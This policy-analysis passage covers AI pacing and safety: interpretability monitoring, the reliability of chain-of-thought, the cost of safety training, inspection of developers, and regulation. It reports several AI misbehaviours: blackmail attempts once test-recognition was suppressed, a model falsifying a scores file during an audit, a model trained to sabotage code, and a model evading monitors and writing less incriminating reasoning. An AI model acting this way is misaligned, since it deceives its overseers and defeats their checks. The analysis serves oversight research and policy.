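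Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but the pattern for "spider" becomes active before it answers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6", so the pattern takes part in the reasoning and isn't just a by-product of it.

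These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and represent a few dozen concepts at a time. When researchers suppressed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost lost the ability to reason in several steps. This is encouraging for monitoring, since a dangerous plan would usually take several steps.

A developer can use the lens to check for at least three things:

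- Test recognition. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it had written anything.
- Falsified results. During an audit before release, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system it was working on, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values.
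- Hidden aims. Researchers had deliberately trained one model to sabotage code. Patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active in it even on ordinary coding requests where its answer looked unremarkable.

The blackmail scenario also supports Apollo Research and OpenAI's worry. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the normal test, but it sometimes did after the researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognizing a test. Switching them off puts a model in an unnatural state and might have had other effects, so this doesn't prove that the model had behaved well only because it recognized the test. But it does mean a clean result in an obviously staged scenario deserves less confidence than it usually gets.

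Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model for a commentary that Anthropic had invited. Anthropic has released the code, so competitors can apply the lens to their own models without changing what their customers receive.

But the lens picks up only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or fragment of a word), and nobody knows what determines which concepts appear. Striking examples also don't show how often the lens would raise false alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 involves sabotage, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of innocent responses. In a million responses, it would catch 90 of the 100 sabotaged ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. A developer would need to know these rates before it could make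 passing a check with the lens a condition for continuing a training run.

### Astra's written reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues found a new source of evidence inside models, but OpenAI reported that an older one, the reasoning that models write down before they act, had become less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra was released in September, Astra was better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

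OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which people asked the model to evade its monitors. Astra was better aligned than Sol by OpenAI's other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

The decline in monitoring makes that improvement harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. Astra would receive half as many flags, 40, if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80% of them, but also if it misbehaved in 80 and the monitor caught only half. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra was better aligned, including tests of whether it stayed within its authorized scope, so a weaker monitor probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, OpenAI concluded that developers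 need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

Competition could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that passes information through the same part of a model repeatedly. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Efficient designs spread between competitors without any agreement, and this one could make every developer's monitoring less reliable.

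### Measurements of safety cost

Few studies measure what developers give up to make models safe, and most measure only a small part of it. Researchers usually compare a model's test scores before and after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance that the training causes. If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

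Earlier results differ on how large that drop is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that this loss is inevitable. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers have reduced it by using examples with shorter reasoning and by freezing, during safety training, the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that existing studies measure different things under the same name, and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one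 must fall when the other rises. The results of Chen and colleagues support this approach, since general knowledge barely fell while instruction-following fell every time, and a study that measured only one of them would have missed the difference.

Test scores also leave out much of what a developer gives up, including engineers' time, delays to a release and the computing power a monitor uses. OpenAI's figure of 20% for its expanded internal monitoring is a rare public number of this kind. The company has since added monitoring to all of Astra's external work that involves tools, but describes the overhead only as "significant".

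A developer in a race would most like to know how much time it would lose by using a safety method. On Epoch AI's index, safety training that lowered a model's score by one point would set its developer back a little under four weeks, or roughly half to three quarters of the typical lead between the top two American developers. None of these studies reports its results as lost time, so a company can't tell whether using a safety method would make it lose first place, and it has a reason to assume it would.

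### Does AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

If AI speeds up safety research, developers could achieve more in a short pause. But the same AI can do capability research, so the balance between the two matters more than the speed of either.

The evidence on capability is extensive but hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic can now produce code faster than its staff can review it. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. But faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI-assisted research mixed, because benchmarks leave out ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change improved a model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that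 the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys are hard to calibrate.

The tests on the safety side are the ten faults and an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In the earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a step towards supervising models that are smarter than people. In both experiments the agents had a score to improve, as in most automated capability research.

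That condition is the main reason to expect safety to fall behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A developer can quickly see whether a model has become better at coding, but has no comparable test for whether it deceives people when it matters. Chen and colleagues raise a related problem. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took 30 minutes to train, whereas some faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. This is one person's forecast, but it follows from the same difference in how quickly and clearly researchers can test their results.

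Suppose AI does some research tasks ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If those tasks make up 60% of a capability project, the project becomes about 2.2 times as fast. If they make up only 30% of a safety project, because people still have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result, the safety project becomes about 1.4 times as fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a gap would make pacing harder to sustain.

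A developer could correct an imbalance of this size by moving resources. If it had been spending 20% of its research effort on safety, it would need to spend about 28% to keep safety and capabilities progress in the same proportion. This modest change should be easier with AI agents than with people, who can't switch fields quickly. The experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that the obstacle would be the company's unwillingness to make it.

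Moving resources into safety research wouldn't help if the research were wrong and nobody noticed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated safety research could contain systematic errors even if the AI doing it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves judgments that people can't easily check, such as whether a set of tests covers the dangers that matter. A large body of convincing but flawed work could leave a developer falsely confident that its next model was safe. Mistakes in capability research are usually easier to notice, because the resulting model performs worse than expected.

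Automated loops also need rules about what counts as an improvement. *ReSI* (2026) observes that systems which repeatedly rewrite AI research agents have mainly improved performance on coding and research tasks. It applies a limited version of this process to safety, in which every change must pass a fixed check on several measures before the next round begins. Such a check can prevent a known loss, but like the checks on the ten faults, it can't detect damage that nobody thought to measure.

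Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to automate the creation of tests as well. One proposal is a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic evaluation that a model would find hard to recognize as a test. Another is to train a model on the faults of past AI systems to predict which faults the next generation will have. If either works, more of safety research would have the quick feedback that capability research already has.

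## Research and rules that let rivals check each other

Even if good, cheap safety methods exist, a developer can't tell from the outside whether a rival is using them or has slowed down. So a developer that would slow down if its rivals did has to plan for the possibility that one of them is secretly racing.

Imperfect inspection can still help. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 60% chance that developer B is holding back, but A needs to be two thirds sure before it will do the same, so it races. If inspectors with an 80% chance of catching cheating examine B and find none, A's estimate rises to 88%, and A holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, where A does better by racing whatever B does, inspection helps only if someone can punish the cheating it reveals.

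### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement to slow down could cover four things:

- **Training runs:** when a developer starts, stops or postpones training a model.
- **Computing use:** how many chips it has, and how it divides them between research, safety and customers.
- **Capability:** what its best models can do, including unreleased ones.
- **AI that builds AI:** how much of its research AI agents do, and which models they run on.

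Evidence about one kind of AI work can mislead inspectors about another. Anthropic, for instance, postponed a training run in November but continued smaller-scale research. If the danger comes from recursive self-improvement, inspectors most need to see how a company uses AI in its own research, but that use leaves few traces outside the company.

| Tool | What it can show | How a developer could evade it | How ready it is |
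|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company follows its own rules, and which models its researchers use | Keep them away from some projects, or redact their findings | In use at Anthropic on a small scale |
| Computing records | How many chips a company runs, and roughly for what | Use undeclared or rented chips | The records exist, but rivals can't check them |
| Chip-based checks | Whether a data centre is running a large training job | Use older chips, or tamper with new ones | Mostly at the research stage |
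| Independent audits | Whether safeguards work when tested | Choose a lenient auditor | Common, but without a shared standard |
| Shared capability measures | How advanced a model is | Submit a weaker model, or improve in ways the measure misses | OpenAI proposed one in November |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect, because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity. Governments could limit the number of calculations in a run, track chips from the factory, and have chips keep records for inspectors. Inspectors who examined a random tenth of a country's data centres would have an 88% chance of finding a secret run spread over 20 centres, but only a 10% chance of finding one that fits in a single centre.

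Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which looks similar to serving customers. Limits on computing power also weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit set today would, after three years, allow models as capable as those that now need eight times the limit.

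In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but think the option is worth preparing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators don't need new chips, so companies could admit them quickly. In September, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators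 would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

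METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that evaluators lack the full access of an employee. Not seeing the architecture could matter a great deal, because if Anthropic adopted a looped design like that of OpenAI's Astra, METR might have to infer from the model's behaviour that its reasoning had become harder to read.

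Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, as saying that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can still deter cheating if they choose which records to open, because the company can't predict what they will ask for. They also need to speak to staff in private. METR asked for such interviews the day before Anthropic's announcement, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

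Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR is funded by donations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and they could stop doing both after a critical report. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said the main findings stayed the same. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

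Evaluators would also have to report on capability quickly, since hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose a leader six weeks ahead agrees to slow to half speed and does so, while the runner-up secretly continues at full speed. The lead disappears in 12 weeks. If evaluators and the runner-up spent three months arguing over redactions, the leader would learn of the cheating only after losing its lead. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but prevent the same people from comparing two developers.

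### Measuring how well a model predicts text

A common score would let developers compare capability without revealing how they achieved it. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as that score and published the company's results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tests its models on company code kept out of training and reports the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began solving mathematics problems that had been open for years. If the logarithms are natural, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

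Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between perplexities of 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Unlike a limit based on known dangers, a limit on perplexity could therefore stop developers before they reach a danger nobody has thought to test for.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki admits:

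- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond to any particular task.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score.

Dividing a model's total prediction error by the number of characters, rather than tokens, is a simple solution to part of the comparison problem. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total error of 200. One splits the text into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while the other splits it into 200 and scores 1.0. Per character, both score 0.2. But a developer whose training data resembled the test text would still have an advantage, so an outside body would need to keep a varied set of test texts secret.

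The third weakness is more serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar published scores, although they are nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining, so a limit just below GPT-4's score might have allowed almost all of that progress.

Later limits are difficult to set because the lowest possible score is unknown, so the same improvement could be a large advance or a small one. If the minimum is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.3, it removes only 13%.

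The proposal also doesn't include a first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify which safety milestone would let developers pass a limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity would be more useful as one of several warning signs than as the only limit.

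### Amodei's five principles

Voluntary inspection covers only developers that agree to it. In November Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five principles that Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
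2. The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Every company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

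The first two principles would extend oversight to models that never reach the public. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators can reliably tell which models will be dangerous. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that they fear companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The period is 14 days at Anthropic and would be 60 to 90 days under his proposed law. He would also let a qualified agency extend it. People could use the time to study a model before it influenced its successor.

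The wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company can keep using its older model. If the new model would make research 50% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back about five days, since the same research would have taken a little over nine days with the new model.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
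|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 50% faster | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Three times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The comparison with a control rod fits because the rule has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most. The rule also limits how often a new model can help build its successor, to about four times a year with a 90-day wait or up to 26 times with a 14-day wait. Andrew Yoon, of the safety group CivAI, thinks even Amodei's proposed waits would let progress accelerate dramatically.

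Companies could avoid the waiting period by releasing improvements in small steps, each not "significantly more capable" than the last. To prevent this, the law would have to be based on the total gain since the last model that completed a waiting period. Inspectors would also need records of which model each research agent used, and embedded evaluators are well placed to check those records.

### The White House Accord

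The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

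It had no deadlines either until officials met the companies on 3 December. According to Channel NewsAsia (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance.

The accord's deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. But six auditors using six methods could produce reports that nobody can compare, and a company could meet every deadline without slowing down. The signatories' agreement to meet regularly to develop shared standards may be more useful, since common tests would also help inspectors enforce a later limit on the speed of AI development.

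### When companies agree to slow down

A company can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but agreeing with rivals to slow down is riskier. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such an agreement could face a challenge under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research cover only part of what a pacing agreement would involve.

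Sharing safety information is easier to defend under antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites 2014 federal guidance that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The guidance doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic how to fix a security flaw, but it is less certain that the two could legally agree to stop training until they had fixed it.

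This distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement between the companies. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. But an agreed speed limit goes further than talking about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

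In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July statement about competitive pressure. Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily made an agreement. But a company that wants to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too has to tell them so, and a plaintiff could present that offer as evidence of collusion.

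Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A law setting the same limit for everyone would be more secure, because companies wouldn't need a private agreement with their competitors.

### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would set the standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* similarly argues that the accord's signatories would gain if Congress later turned it into law, because they already have most of the required teams and committees, while smaller competitors would have to build them from nothing.

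Fixed costs favour large companies. If inspections cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by exempting companies far from the frontier, although a small company would face the cost as it caught up.

Limits on capability and speed could instead help the leader's followers. If the leader has to stop at a threshold, its followers can catch up. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a follower can use its new model immediately while the leader waits up to 90 days. The objection is therefore stronger against costly audits and privately written standards than against the waiting period.

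The companies' lobbying is better evidence of their intentions than their essays are. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei now promises to make his five principles a top priority. Congress could test that promise with a bill that contains them, including the power to block Anthropic's own training runs.

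Regulators could also abuse their power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about the officials who would control it. Courts, published reasons for each decision and several competing auditors would reduce this danger but slow urgent decisions.

### Washington and Beijing

No American law can bind Chinese developers. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An incident report can reveal a shared danger, but it doesn't show how fast the other side is developing AI, and a government can choose not to send one.

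The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes how Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a limit on the overall pace of AI would be the hardest. The harder agreements would also need more intrusive inspection. Outsiders can test whether a released model helps people make biological weapons, but to enforce a speed limit they would have to know what happens inside research laboratories.

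Distrust makes such access difficult to negotiate. China Daily compared Amodei's proposed arrangement to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. Vaynman and Volpe also warn that inspectors could learn military or economic secrets.

Verification may also arrive too late. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, whereas new chips, inspection rules and a treaty could take years. Once available, the new chips may spread quickly. If computing capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and every new chip includes a verification feature, chips without it would provide only a quarter of the total capacity after a year. But the old chips would still exist, and a government could use them for a secret training run as large as any possible today.

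A modest slowdown requires less verification than a complete halt. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps going at full speed. The American lead would last seven months if the United States stopped and 14 if it continued at half speed. Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and informants might reveal large-scale cheating in that time. This supports Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage.

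The margin would shrink if China used AI to double its speed, because it would close the gap in under five months. Since China is already behind, it would also have less time to respond to American cheating. Governments therefore have good reason to start with crude checks on chips and data centres now, before AI speeds up research so much that a few months of undetected work could decide the race.
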